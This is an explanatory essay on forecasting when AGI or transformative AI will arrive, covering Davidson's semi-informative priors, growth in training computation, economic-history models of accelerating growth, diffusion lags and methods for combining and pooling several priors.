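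Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to the same month and also puts the cost of the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing their size.

Computation has grown by 3.2 factors of ten since GPT-3, faster than the cautious path allowed. Because this growth did not produce AGI, it counts as further failure and is not in itself a reason to raise the forecast. With the exchange-rate method, these failures lower the chance that the next factor of ten succeeds from 2.2% to 2.0%. With the even spread, they raise it from 4.4% to 5.2%, because they rule out the low end of a range whose top stays fixed. Both changes are small, and the forecast depends much more on how many factors of ten developers will add between now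 and 2036.

The table recalculates the average of the four methods for several possible sizes of the largest training run. It assumes that Grok 4's training run will still be the largest at the end of 2026 and that nobody will have built AGI by then. Where Davidson gives a figure for 2021, the table's figure is within a percentage point of his.

| Growth of the largest run | Operations by the end of 2036 | AGI by 2036, seen from the start of 2021 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
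|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious path ($100 million) | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 11% | 0.4% |
| Middle path ($1 billion) | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 14% | 4% |
| Aggressive path ($100 billion) | 6.5 × 10²⁹ | 19% | 10% |
| Tripling every year from Grok 4 | 3 × 10³¹ | 24% | 15% |
| Growing fivefold every year from Grok 4 | 5 × 10³³ | 29% | 21% |

The cautious path now makes sense only for someone who expects the largest training run to stop growing almost immediately. The middle path, which Davidson used in his final calculation, leaves room for about a tenfold increase over ten years. To keep his central estimate of 15%, a forecaster has to expect the largest run to triple every year until 2036.

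Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but another ten years of growth at that rate looks impossible. If the price of computation falls as slowly as Davidson assumed, a training run at the end of those ten years would cost about $270 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Even if the price keeps falling as fast as it seems to have fallen between GPT-3 and Grok 4, that run would cost about $20 trillion. If training computation instead tripled every year, the final run would cost about $1.6 trillion with the slower fall in price and $120 billion with the faster one.

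There are other reasons to expect a slowdown. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI thinks runs may stop getting longer around 2027. That would reduce fivefold growth to slightly less than threefold, though developers could make up for it by using more chips. The leading developers have also been increasing their share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that five of them together probably still used less than half of it at the end of 2025, so they could at most roughly double their share before they had to wait for the world's supply to grow.

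A path between the aggressive one and yearly tripling therefore seems reasonable, which gives 10% to 15%. So the estimate based on computation has held up better than the one based on calendar years, which fell from 4.2% to 2.6% over the same period. If developers have secretly done a training run ten times larger than Grok 4, the aggressive path's 10% drops to about 7%, because one more factor of ten has passed without producing transformative AI and only about two remain.

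The largest run is also an imperfect measure of effort. If no training run was larger than Grok 4's in the year after its release, then by Davidson's definition nobody attempted AGI in that year, however much computing power developers put into experiments. He would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research, but found it harder to measure and forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes new estimates that come closer to that total. They cover the computing power of five leading developers, but include what is used to run finished models for customers.

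### When to start counting

Davidson defines the start date as a time such that failure before it tells us very little about the chance of success after it. Besides 1956, he considers 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. Someone could also argue for 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. The latest candidate is 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy machines as powerful as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. With calendar years as trials, he gets these probabilities of AGI by 2036, seen from 2021, for four first-trial probabilities:

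| Start date | At 1/50 | At 1/100 | At 1/300 | At 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

Counting from 5000 BC gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as 2019, so thousands of early failures dominate the estimate. Davidson avoids this by giving ancient years less weight, in proportion to world population, economic growth or technological progress, which he measures by the growth of French income per person. He scales the weights so that an average year between 1956 and 2020 still counts as one trial. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 168, 220 or 139 trials, depending on the measure. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate rises from 0.22% to about 3%.

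After this correction, starting the count in ancient times is equivalent to starting it in 1956 with a slightly more pessimistic prior. With 139 earlier failures, a first-trial probability of 1/100 in 5000 BC becomes 1/239 by 1956, and the forecasts from then on are the same as if the count had started in 1956 at 1/239. A skeptic therefore can't get the forecast below about 1% just by pointing out how long people have dreamed of thinking machines.

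Starting the count later raises the estimated probability of AGI because it ignores earlier failures. The effect is strongest when the first-trial probability is high, because only a forecaster who expected AGI to be easy would have learned much from those failures.

Davidson's high estimate for researcher-years shows this clearly. It uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 16% growth, so each year of AI research counts as about 3.5 ordinary years:

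- starting in 1956: 56 ÷ (99 + 226 + 56) ≈ 15%
- starting in 2000: 56 ÷ (99 + 71 + 56) ≈ 25%

With his central inputs, the same change of date raises the result only from 8% to 10%. When he measures trials in computation, a high first-trial probability and a late start give 28%, the highest figure in his summary of the different units.

A forecaster who starts counting in 2000 excludes earlier failures on the grounds that computers were too weak. This is plausible, but a similar argument could be made for later dates too. Someone could restart the count whenever a new method or a bigger machine made earlier work look hopeless, and would never have to learn from failure. The histories behind the first-trial probability of 1/300 don't help much in choosing between 1956 and 2000, because their own starting points are debatable.

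### Whether the unit is neutral

Davidson's isolated person receives yearly reports on researchers and computing power, but the reports could instead have covered the amount of digital text or the number of neuroscience papers. Computing power is included because people now believe it matters for AI. Epoch AI points out that measuring attempts in computation means assuming that growth in training computation is a key driver of AI progress. A forecaster in 1956 who expected AGI to come from a better theory of logic would have had no reason to count the operations in the largest training run.

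Davidson describes the assumption that computation matters as an addition to what the isolated person may know. He also acknowledges that his use of the ImageNet result isn't strictly allowed and that the biological hypotheses depart somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. He includes them because they give broadly similar answers to his other methods. But all the computation methods assume that computation matters, so their agreement can't support that assumption.

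Counting researcher-years assumes much less. It assumes that more research generally brings more progress, with diminishing returns, and there is evidence for this from many fields. Counting calendar years also involves an assumption, because it gives a year of work in a tiny field the same weight as a year in a huge one. Researcher-years are probably the best of the three units for someone who wants a prior based on how research usually goes. However, normal growth is uncertain enough that a 2021 estimate of 5% is about as defensible as one of 8%.

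Reports about effort can also be evidence about results. Davidson notes that fast growth in the number of researchers is evidence of impressive progress, though his formula doesn't use this evidence, and that a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier investments have paid off. An isolated person who reads that the cost of the largest training run has risen a hundredfold in five years could reasonably guess that AI systems have started doing something valuable.

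The computation estimate is thus partly an inside view. A forecaster with good reason to think that computation drives AI should still use it. But a forecaster who has used that theory to raise the prior from 4% to 15% should not later treat the rapid growth of training runs as a reason to raise it again.

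## Setting a prior from economic history

A forecaster can also set a prior by asking how often the world economy has changed as much as AGI would change it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, took up this question because his colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times as fast as now. Any strong reason to rule out such growth would also rule out transformative AI in that sense. The last 150 years of economic history suggest that growth won't speed up this much, but the last 10,000 years suggest that it could.

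### Steady growth and accelerating growth

In the leading economies, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers spread during that time without changing the long-run rate much. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes the most natural forecast from this record, in which population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less.

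Economists who have forecast growth for the whole century mostly agree. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. Curves fitted to their answers put the probability of explosive growth, which Davidson defines as more than 30% a year, far below 1%. But the survey gave the experts data only for the twentieth century and included no questions about explosive growth.

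Over a longer period, the growth rate has risen. By Davidson's figures, it took thousands of years to go from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%, and the pattern suggests this would take only decades. An economy growing at 3% doubles in 23 years, and one growing at 30% doubles in less than three. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer.

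The base rate depends heavily on the period chosen. If the only precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, two cases in 10,000 years, the chance of another between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100 is about 1.5%. Applying Gott's formula to the 150 years of steady growth instead gives a 33% chance that the steady period ends by 2100, though it might end in stagnation. So the data that skeptics prefer can produce the higher number. Davidson also argues, without the formula, that 120 years of steady growth is too little to rule out an increase. Before considering any theory, he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it. He would rely more on the recent record for the near future and more on the long record for distant dates.

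Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If that is how productivity grew during the steady period, its percentage growth rate should gradually fall, and growth in the normal future would be slower than 2%.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, supplied the numbers behind the argument about past jumps that he later had with Yudkowsky. He models two million years of world output as a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate. His preferred version has three, and he adds the growth of animal brains for comparison:

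| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

Industry starts so late because Hanson dates a growth mode from when it contributes more than the older economy does, and in this version the industrial transition is very gradual. World output was actually doubling about every 15 years when he wrote.

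If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the last column, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. But these figures rest on three ratios, one of which compares economies with brains, and they depend on how the eras are combined. Simply adding four eras together fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. With that method, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years.

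The date is even less certain. Hanson assumes that each era lasts for about as many doublings as some earlier era did, and different versions of this assumption give dates from 1963 to 2162. He also tested the models by fitting them only to pre-1900 data. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

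His model does weaken the common argument that growth would already be speeding up if a jump were coming. In one of his examples, a new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, so an economist in 2039 would have seen nothing unusual. Within six years of becoming noticeable, the new mode has multiplied the economy by more than all growth since two million BC did.

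### Roodman's curve

Instead of separate eras, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits a single equation to world output since 10,000 BC. Without its random shocks and a smaller term for depreciation, it is

growth rate = s × outputᴮ

where s and B are constants. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. On this rule the next doubling takes 13 years, the one after that 9, the one after that 6, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 years. Output would become infinite around 2060.

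Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that growth will pass 30% a year by 2043.

Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't think it will. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look, and that output could rise enormously or collapse. An earlier projection of this kind failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population and projected that population would become infinite in November 2026. The curve fit 2,000 years of data, but population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

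Roodman tested his model by refitting it for a series of dates, using only earlier data, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four most recent values, all since 1990, were low in the predicted range. So the model underpredicted output during the industrial revolution and overpredicted it in the last few decades. The second error matters more for forecasting the next few decades.

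Ben Garfinkel doubts that any such equation can describe 10,000 years of history. In the discussion of his *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, he says the process looks too complex and varied to model with one variable, some noise and a few fixed parameters. The early data are also poor. Roodman's series begins with a guess of 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and until about 1800 it mostly tracks estimates of population. Hanson's series has the same weakness, so the two models do not confirm each other as models built on independent data would.

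In his reply, Roodman accepted that growth may speed up in episodes and put "significant weight" on all of those episodes being in the past. He still thinks the curve is useful, because someone who expects stagnation but gives his model even a small probability should take extreme outcomes much more seriously than someone who ignores the model.

### Why growth sped up and then stopped

Knowing why growth accelerated would help us judge whether it could accelerate again. Davidson favors the explanation that new ideas raised output, the extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. Since then the number of researchers has grown quickly, but ideas have become harder to find, and these two trends have roughly offset each other, keeping growth steady. AI that could do people's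 work would restore the loop, because the extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

This account makes the two trends compatible. But if growth stopped accelerating because the loop broke, then extending the old curve to 2047 assumes that something will repair the loop on time. Nothing in the data from ancient farming or the industrial revolution indicates when that will happen. So although the long record shows that growth rates can change, it is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

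Davidson's conclusion claims no more than this. He finds explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain" and thinks stagnation is plausible too. He also finds no good economic reason to dismiss Cotra's probabilities for transformative AI, about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Among the objections he considers, three are especially important:

- **Growth of 30% is far outside anything yet seen.** This is true, but by his figures growth of 3% was once about ten times the highest rate yet seen.
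- **Research gives diminishing returns.** In Roodman's model, growth can accelerate even while each new idea gets harder to find, provided that all the other inputs to production grow along with output.
- **A few tasks that nobody can automate will hold back the rest.** Suppose that every product needs some human work, and that this work takes up 10% of today's labor. Moving everyone onto it would raise output at most tenfold. That is a real ceiling, but at 30% a year the economy would take almost nine years to reach it.

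The third objection is the most serious, because the size of the ceiling depends on which tasks remain, and economic history doesn't show that. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe economists as "far from a consensus" on how AI will affect growth.

### Karnofsky's burden of proof

Karnofsky uses these reports, together with Davidson's priors based on years of effort, to work out how much evidence a forecast of transformative AI needs. Many people find such forecasts too wild to believe. Karnofsky thinks they usually have in mind a simple way of viewing the question that makes the forecast improbable. For example, someone who says their startup will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from the huge number of startups that did not become one. Each such view gives a prior, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to get from that prior to the forecast.

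He makes two kinds of claim about this century: that transformative AI will probably arrive in it, and that it will be the most important century of all, for instance because it leads to a stable civilization that spreads across the galaxy. The table gives his probabilities, the priors he discusses, and the likelihood ratio needed to get from the prior to his probability.

| Claim | Prior | Karnofsky's probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
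|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | over 10% | about 1.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2060 | 13% | about 50% | about 7 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | about 67% | 8 |
| This is the most important century | 0.1% | 15–30% | about 180 to 430 |

The claim about the most important century needs far stronger evidence than the others. The prior for it could be much lower than 0.1%, since a civilization lasting billions of years has tens of millions of centuries. Karnofsky raises this prior by pointing out that people living near the start of such a civilization are in an unusual position, and that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He admits that this still leaves a gap of about a hundredfold.

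He thinks the burden is small for the arrival of transformative AI. People have been trying to build it for less than a century and their spending keeps rising, so the next few decades could account for a large share of all the effort made by then, and AGI may still turn out to be fairly easy.

A skeptic can object that the short history helps only those who already thought AGI might be easy. Someone who starts at 1% for transformative AI by 2100 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach Karnofsky's 67%. Karnofsky could answer that the 1% also needs a defense, but that would show only that the burden of proof is undecided, not that it is light.

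A stronger objection is that Davidson's priors are for machines with certain abilities, while Karnofsky's forecast is interesting because of what those machines would do to the world. He thinks PASTA could raise economic growth to 100% a year or more. This requires the further claim that such AI would change the economy quickly, and the growth models support that claim only if AI replaces human labor widely and without long delays. Two centuries of steady growth, during which many important inventions spread slowly, count against it. Karnofsky says that steady growth makes him especially skeptical of transformative AI by 2036. He also discloses that Open Philanthropy, which he was helping to run, produced the reports he relies on for both the priors and the growth models.

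### The date of an invention and the date of its effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect its economic effects to take decades even if AI methods improve quickly, because companies still have to build products with those methods, and people and institutions then have to change how they work.

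The electrification of factories shows why this takes so long. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large gains came decades after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. American firms bought them for decades before productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

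The 80 years that electrification took, and the 70 that computing took, are therefore base rates for the time between an invention and its full effect, not for how long the invention itself will take. Davidson's probabilities from years of effort are for the date when AGI exists, so they leave out the time it then takes to transform the economy. If that takes 24 years, the probability of a transformed economy by 2060 is the 8% he gave for AGI by 2036, not the 13% he gave for AGI by 2060. If it takes 40 years, the probability of a transformed economy by 2100 is 13%, not the 20% he gave for AGI by 2100.

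*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. This is evidence that large effects have not begun, but it is weak evidence about how close AGI is. If effects lag by decades, the survey results would be much the same whether AGI were five years away or fifty. Someone who believes in slow diffusion therefore can't also treat the lack of faster growth so far as strong evidence that AGI is far off.

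The lag could be shorter for AGI, which might do some of the reorganizing itself. An automated part of the economy could also grow large without waiting for older firms to change. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, one participant imagines such a sector doubling every one or two years. When it makes up 0.1% of the economy, it adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to growth, too little to notice. Seven to thirteen years later, it makes up 10% and adds several points a year. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but young companies often grow fast for a while, and most slow down long before they affect national output.

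### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

AI companies have less reason than most firms to adopt AI slowly, since they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. If better models speed up research enough, they could restore a version of Davidson's loop within the AI industry alone. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more researchers or more computing power.

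They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Their answer depends on three estimates:

1. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, while the total input to research has roughly tripled each year. So tripling the research input has gone with tripling efficiency.
2. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.
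3. Since coding agents came into use, each extra point has made AI research about 9% more productive.

The loop can sustain itself only if those 7 points make research roughly three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. At 9% per point, they make it less than twice as productive, so each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless companies keep adding people and computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that the 9% figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

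The gap between 9% and 15% is less certain than it looks. The 9% comes from AI companies' reports of how much faster their engineers work, and other published estimates would change the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which AI research has already passed. But if research input has grown much faster than threefold, the threshold is higher than 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems.

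A loop that passes the threshold could still slow down. AI may speed up only some parts of the research. If two processes each use half of the computation and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one, overall efficiency only doubles, and the other process then limits further gains. Research may also be hard to divide among a growing number of AI workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes standard growth models for assuming that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are, although it still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion in technology.

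Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI systems could become extremely good at work whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving much more slowly at running a hospital or a building site. Faster research could bring AGI closer if it also solved the harder problems, but the economy might change little in the meantime.

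Researchers disagree about how much of the wider economy would need to be automated to produce explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude from their review of growth models that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output goes to infinity within six years. Automating even 5% of that work would require firms outside the AI industry to hand tasks over to machines, and such firms took decades to make full use of electricity and computers.

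## Combining several priors

Davidson's three units give three different probabilities of AGI by 2036, and no argument for any of them is decisive. A forecaster can keep several priors and weight each by how likely it is to be the right one. Using only the most convincing prior would mean treating the rest as certainly wrong, which hardly anyone believes. The weights form a hyperprior, which the forecaster also has to update.

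### How the weights change

Davidson considers someone who can't choose between first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 and gives each a weight of 50% in 1956. Trials are calendar years, with one virtual success. If 1/100 is the right starting point, there was a 61% chance of seeing no AGI by the end of 2020. If 1/1000 is right, the chance was 94%. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the matching figure:

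- 1/100: 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.30
- 1/1000: 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47

Dividing by the total turns these into weights of 39% and 61%. The two priors give AGI by 2036 probabilities of 8.9% and 1.5%, so the mixture gives

0.39 × 8.9% + 0.61 × 1.5% = 4.4%

With the original weights it would have been 5.2%. Six more years without AGI barely change the weights. From the end of 2026, the mixture gives 2.7%, mainly because fewer years remain.

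Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, but changed his mind after working through examples like this one. A button either has a 50% chance of making a sound on every press or never makes a sound, and Alex thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If Alex never changes these weights, each press gets a 25% chance, which implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses. That contradicts Alex's 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, and someone could use the contradiction to sell Alex a set of bets that is sure to lose money. If Alex updates after each silent press, the chance for the next one falls from 25% to 17% and then to 10%, and the total for three presses is a consistent 44%.

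Failures now lower the forecast both by reducing each prior's estimate and by shifting weight towards the more pessimistic priors. This is legitimate, because Laplace's rule also averages over possible yearly chances and reweights them after each failure. But a forecaster who chose the number of virtual successes to get a reasonable overall update should raise that number slightly when adding a hyperprior, from 0.5 to 0.65 in Davidson's example.

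The reweighting matters most when the mixture includes a very optimistic prior. If the forecaster adds a prior with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and gives all three priors equal weight, the new prior's weight falls from 33% to 7% by 2021, and the reweighting lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. A prior with a late start date loses much less weight because few failures count against it, even if there was no good reason for the late start.

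### Allowing for impossibility

All the priors so far imply that AGI will arrive eventually if research continues for long enough. Davidson also gives some weight to AGI being impossible. Continued failure always raises this weight, since it is exactly what someone who thought AGI impossible would expect. The table shows what happens when the weight starts at 20%:

| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | AGI by 2036, no weight on impossibility | AGI by 2036, 20% weight | Weight on impossibility by 2021 |
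|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

In the last row, a forecaster who began by thinking AGI was either easy or impossible ends up two-thirds sure it is impossible. Davidson finds that much confidence implausible after only 64 years, and takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

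His central mixture initially gives a 10% weight to AGI being impossible. Part of that weight covers a different possibility, that AGI needs so many separate breakthroughs that a century of work has almost no chance of producing it. Adding the weight could lower the forecast too much, because a forecaster who settled on a 25% chance of AGI in the first century may already have allowed for impossibility. To keep that 25% after adding the 10% weight, they would have to raise the first-trial probability from 1/300 to about 1/260, which raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 3.7% to 4.1%.

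### Davidson's final figures

Davidson chose the weights by intuition. He thought computation deserved less weight because the reasoning behind it is more speculative, and more because it uses more information about the effort going into AI. He found these considerations about equally persuasive, so in the central case the three units get equal weight:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
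| First-trial probability | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on training computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth of researcher-years | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
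| **AGI by 2100** | 5.3% | 20% | 35% |

His summary rounds the figures for 2036 to 1%, 8% and 18%. The low case also uses 0.5 virtual successes, and the high case starts counting calendar years and researcher-years in 2000. The figures for 2100 assume that AI research grows at only 4.3% a year after 2036 and that spending on the largest run stops rising, which is why 64 more years add only about 12 percentage points to the central estimate.

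Rebuilding the central mixture behind Davidson's best-known number from its parts gives about 7.3%. Calendar years contribute 1.4 percentage points, researcher-years 2.1, and computation the rest. The evolution method alone contributes 2.8 points, more than a third of the total, although it started with only 15% of the weight and Davidson doesn't literally believe the hypothesis behind it. If that weight went to the exchange-rate method instead, the total would be about 5.9%.

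Changing one input at a time shows which choices matter most:

| Change to the central case | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| First-trial probability of 1/1000 | 4.7% |
| First-trial probability of 1/100 | 10% |
| Weights from the low case | 4.1% |
| Weights from the high case | 8.7% |
| $100 billion for the largest run | 8.8% |
| 0.5 virtual successes | 6.6% |

Most of the spread comes from the first-trial probability and the choice of whether to count computation at all. Davidson considers his low and high cases fairly extreme because each combines several choices that push the estimate in the same direction.

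He calculated that the central estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. If no system has qualified by the end of 2026 and Grok 4's training run is still the largest, the same mixture gives about 3%. This figure keeps his assumption of a $1 billion run in 2036, which now looks low. Assuming a $100 billion run instead gives about 5%, and assuming that the largest run triples in size every year gives about 6%.

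### When AGI needs several achievements

Davidson used models with several required tasks to check whether the shape of his curve mattered. These models also involve a mixture, because the forecaster doesn't know which tasks researchers have already finished.

If AGI requires two independent achievements, each with a first-trial probability of about 1/100, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is under 1%, compared with 3% if it requires one achievement with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Davidson keeps the chance for the first century at 25%, so the probability removed from the early years moves to later ones, raising the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%.

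At the start of 2021, the forecaster knows only that at least one achievement is missing. On this model, there is a 56% chance that exactly one is missing, which gives AGI an 8.9% chance of arriving by 2036, and a 44% chance that both are missing, which gives it a 0.8% chance. The weighted average is just over 5%. The small rise in the estimate depends entirely on the forecaster not knowing whether one or both are missing, because learning that both were would cut the estimate to less than a sixth of its value.

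If the achievements have to come in order, AGI is even less likely in the early years. In Davidson's simulation with ten steps and at most one step a year, the yearly chance of AGI stays below that of the single-task rule for about 50 years and then rises above it. He wouldn't accept a model that kept the chance very low for much longer, because he thinks nobody in 1956 had grounds to say that AGI involved too many steps for researchers to finish by 2020.

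A forecaster who thinks AGI needs unusually many breakthroughs can lower the chance for the first century. But jumbo jets and antibiotics also needed many breakthroughs, and the 1/300 figure is already based partly on their histories.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

A hyperprior takes a weighted average of the probabilities from several priors. This is correct if exactly one prior is right and each weight is the chance that its prior is the right one. It is less obviously correct for combining the forecasts of several people, who may each know something the others don't.

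The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* asks what to believe when one expert gives an event a 10% probability, another gives it 1%, and you don't know which of them to trust. The average is 5.5%. A popular alternative is to convert the probabilities to odds (1 to 9 and 1 to 99) and take their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. That gives odds of about 1 to 30, or 3.2%.

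The main theoretical argument for using odds is that the result is the same whether the experts update before or after their views are pooled. Suppose both experts learn something with a likelihood ratio of 10. Their probabilities rise to 53% and 9%, and the geometric mean of the new odds corresponds to 25%. Updating the pooled 3.2% directly also gives 25%. With plain averages, the order changes the result, since averaging the updated probabilities gives 31%, while updating the 5.5% average gives 37%.

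The inconsistency comes from keeping the weights fixed, and a hyperprior avoids it by updating them along with the probabilities. The evidence was more likely on the view of the expert who said 10%, so that expert's weight rises from 50% to 64%, and the weighted average of the updated probabilities is also 37%.

Geometric pooling can also give too much weight to an extremely confident forecast. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another gives it a one-in-a-million chance, the geometric mean of the odds implies a 0.1% risk, while the average of the two probabilities is 25%. Unless you have good reason to trust the second engineer's extreme confidence, the average is the better guide to whether to drive across.

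On ordinary forecasting questions, pooling odds has done slightly better than averaging probabilities. Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that the geometric mean of the odds beat both the average and the median on about 1,300 people's answers to 69 geopolitical questions. It also beat both on roughly 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, though giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy there by about twice as much as switching from probabilities to odds. We can't tell from these tests how to pool models of AGI, which disagree more and whose results nobody has been able to score.

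### Two published sets of weights

In a 2023 review, Epoch AI used both methods. It averaged the probabilities from five explicit models, on the grounds that their assumptions exclude one another, and pooled the odds for five forecasts based on judgment. Eight staff members rated how far they trusted each forecast. These were the models, with the average weight each received:

| Model | AGI or transformative AI by 2050 | By 2100 | Weight |
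|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate of the computation needed | 47% | 78% | 50% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 11% | 20% | 28% |
| Past jumps in economic growth, following Hanson | 8% | 21% | 16% |
| Number of AI insights still needed | 8% | 15% | 3% |
| Simulating a human brain | 25% | 88% | 3% |
| **Weighted average** | 27% | 54% | |

The three models that Epoch AI classes as outside views each gave transformative AI at most an 11% chance of arriving by 2050. The pooled judgments from surveys, Metaculus, a team of successful forecasters and two individuals gave 57%. Epoch AI thought most of those people were relying on recent progress in machine learning rather than on base rates. The ten forecasts also defined the event differently, so even a perfect pooling method would have given the probability of a slightly ill-defined event.

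For 2050, the weights seem to matter more than the pooling method, although Epoch AI warned that its results depended on both, and more on the pooling method. Pooling the odds in the table instead of the probabilities lowers the result from about 29% to 24%. (Epoch AI's 27% comes from curves that it fitted to each forecast.) Applying each staff member's weights separately gives results from 16% to 41%, mostly because one gave Cotra's model a weight of 14% and another gave it 83%. The pooling method could matter more for the median date, since the insights model has a median after the year 3000.

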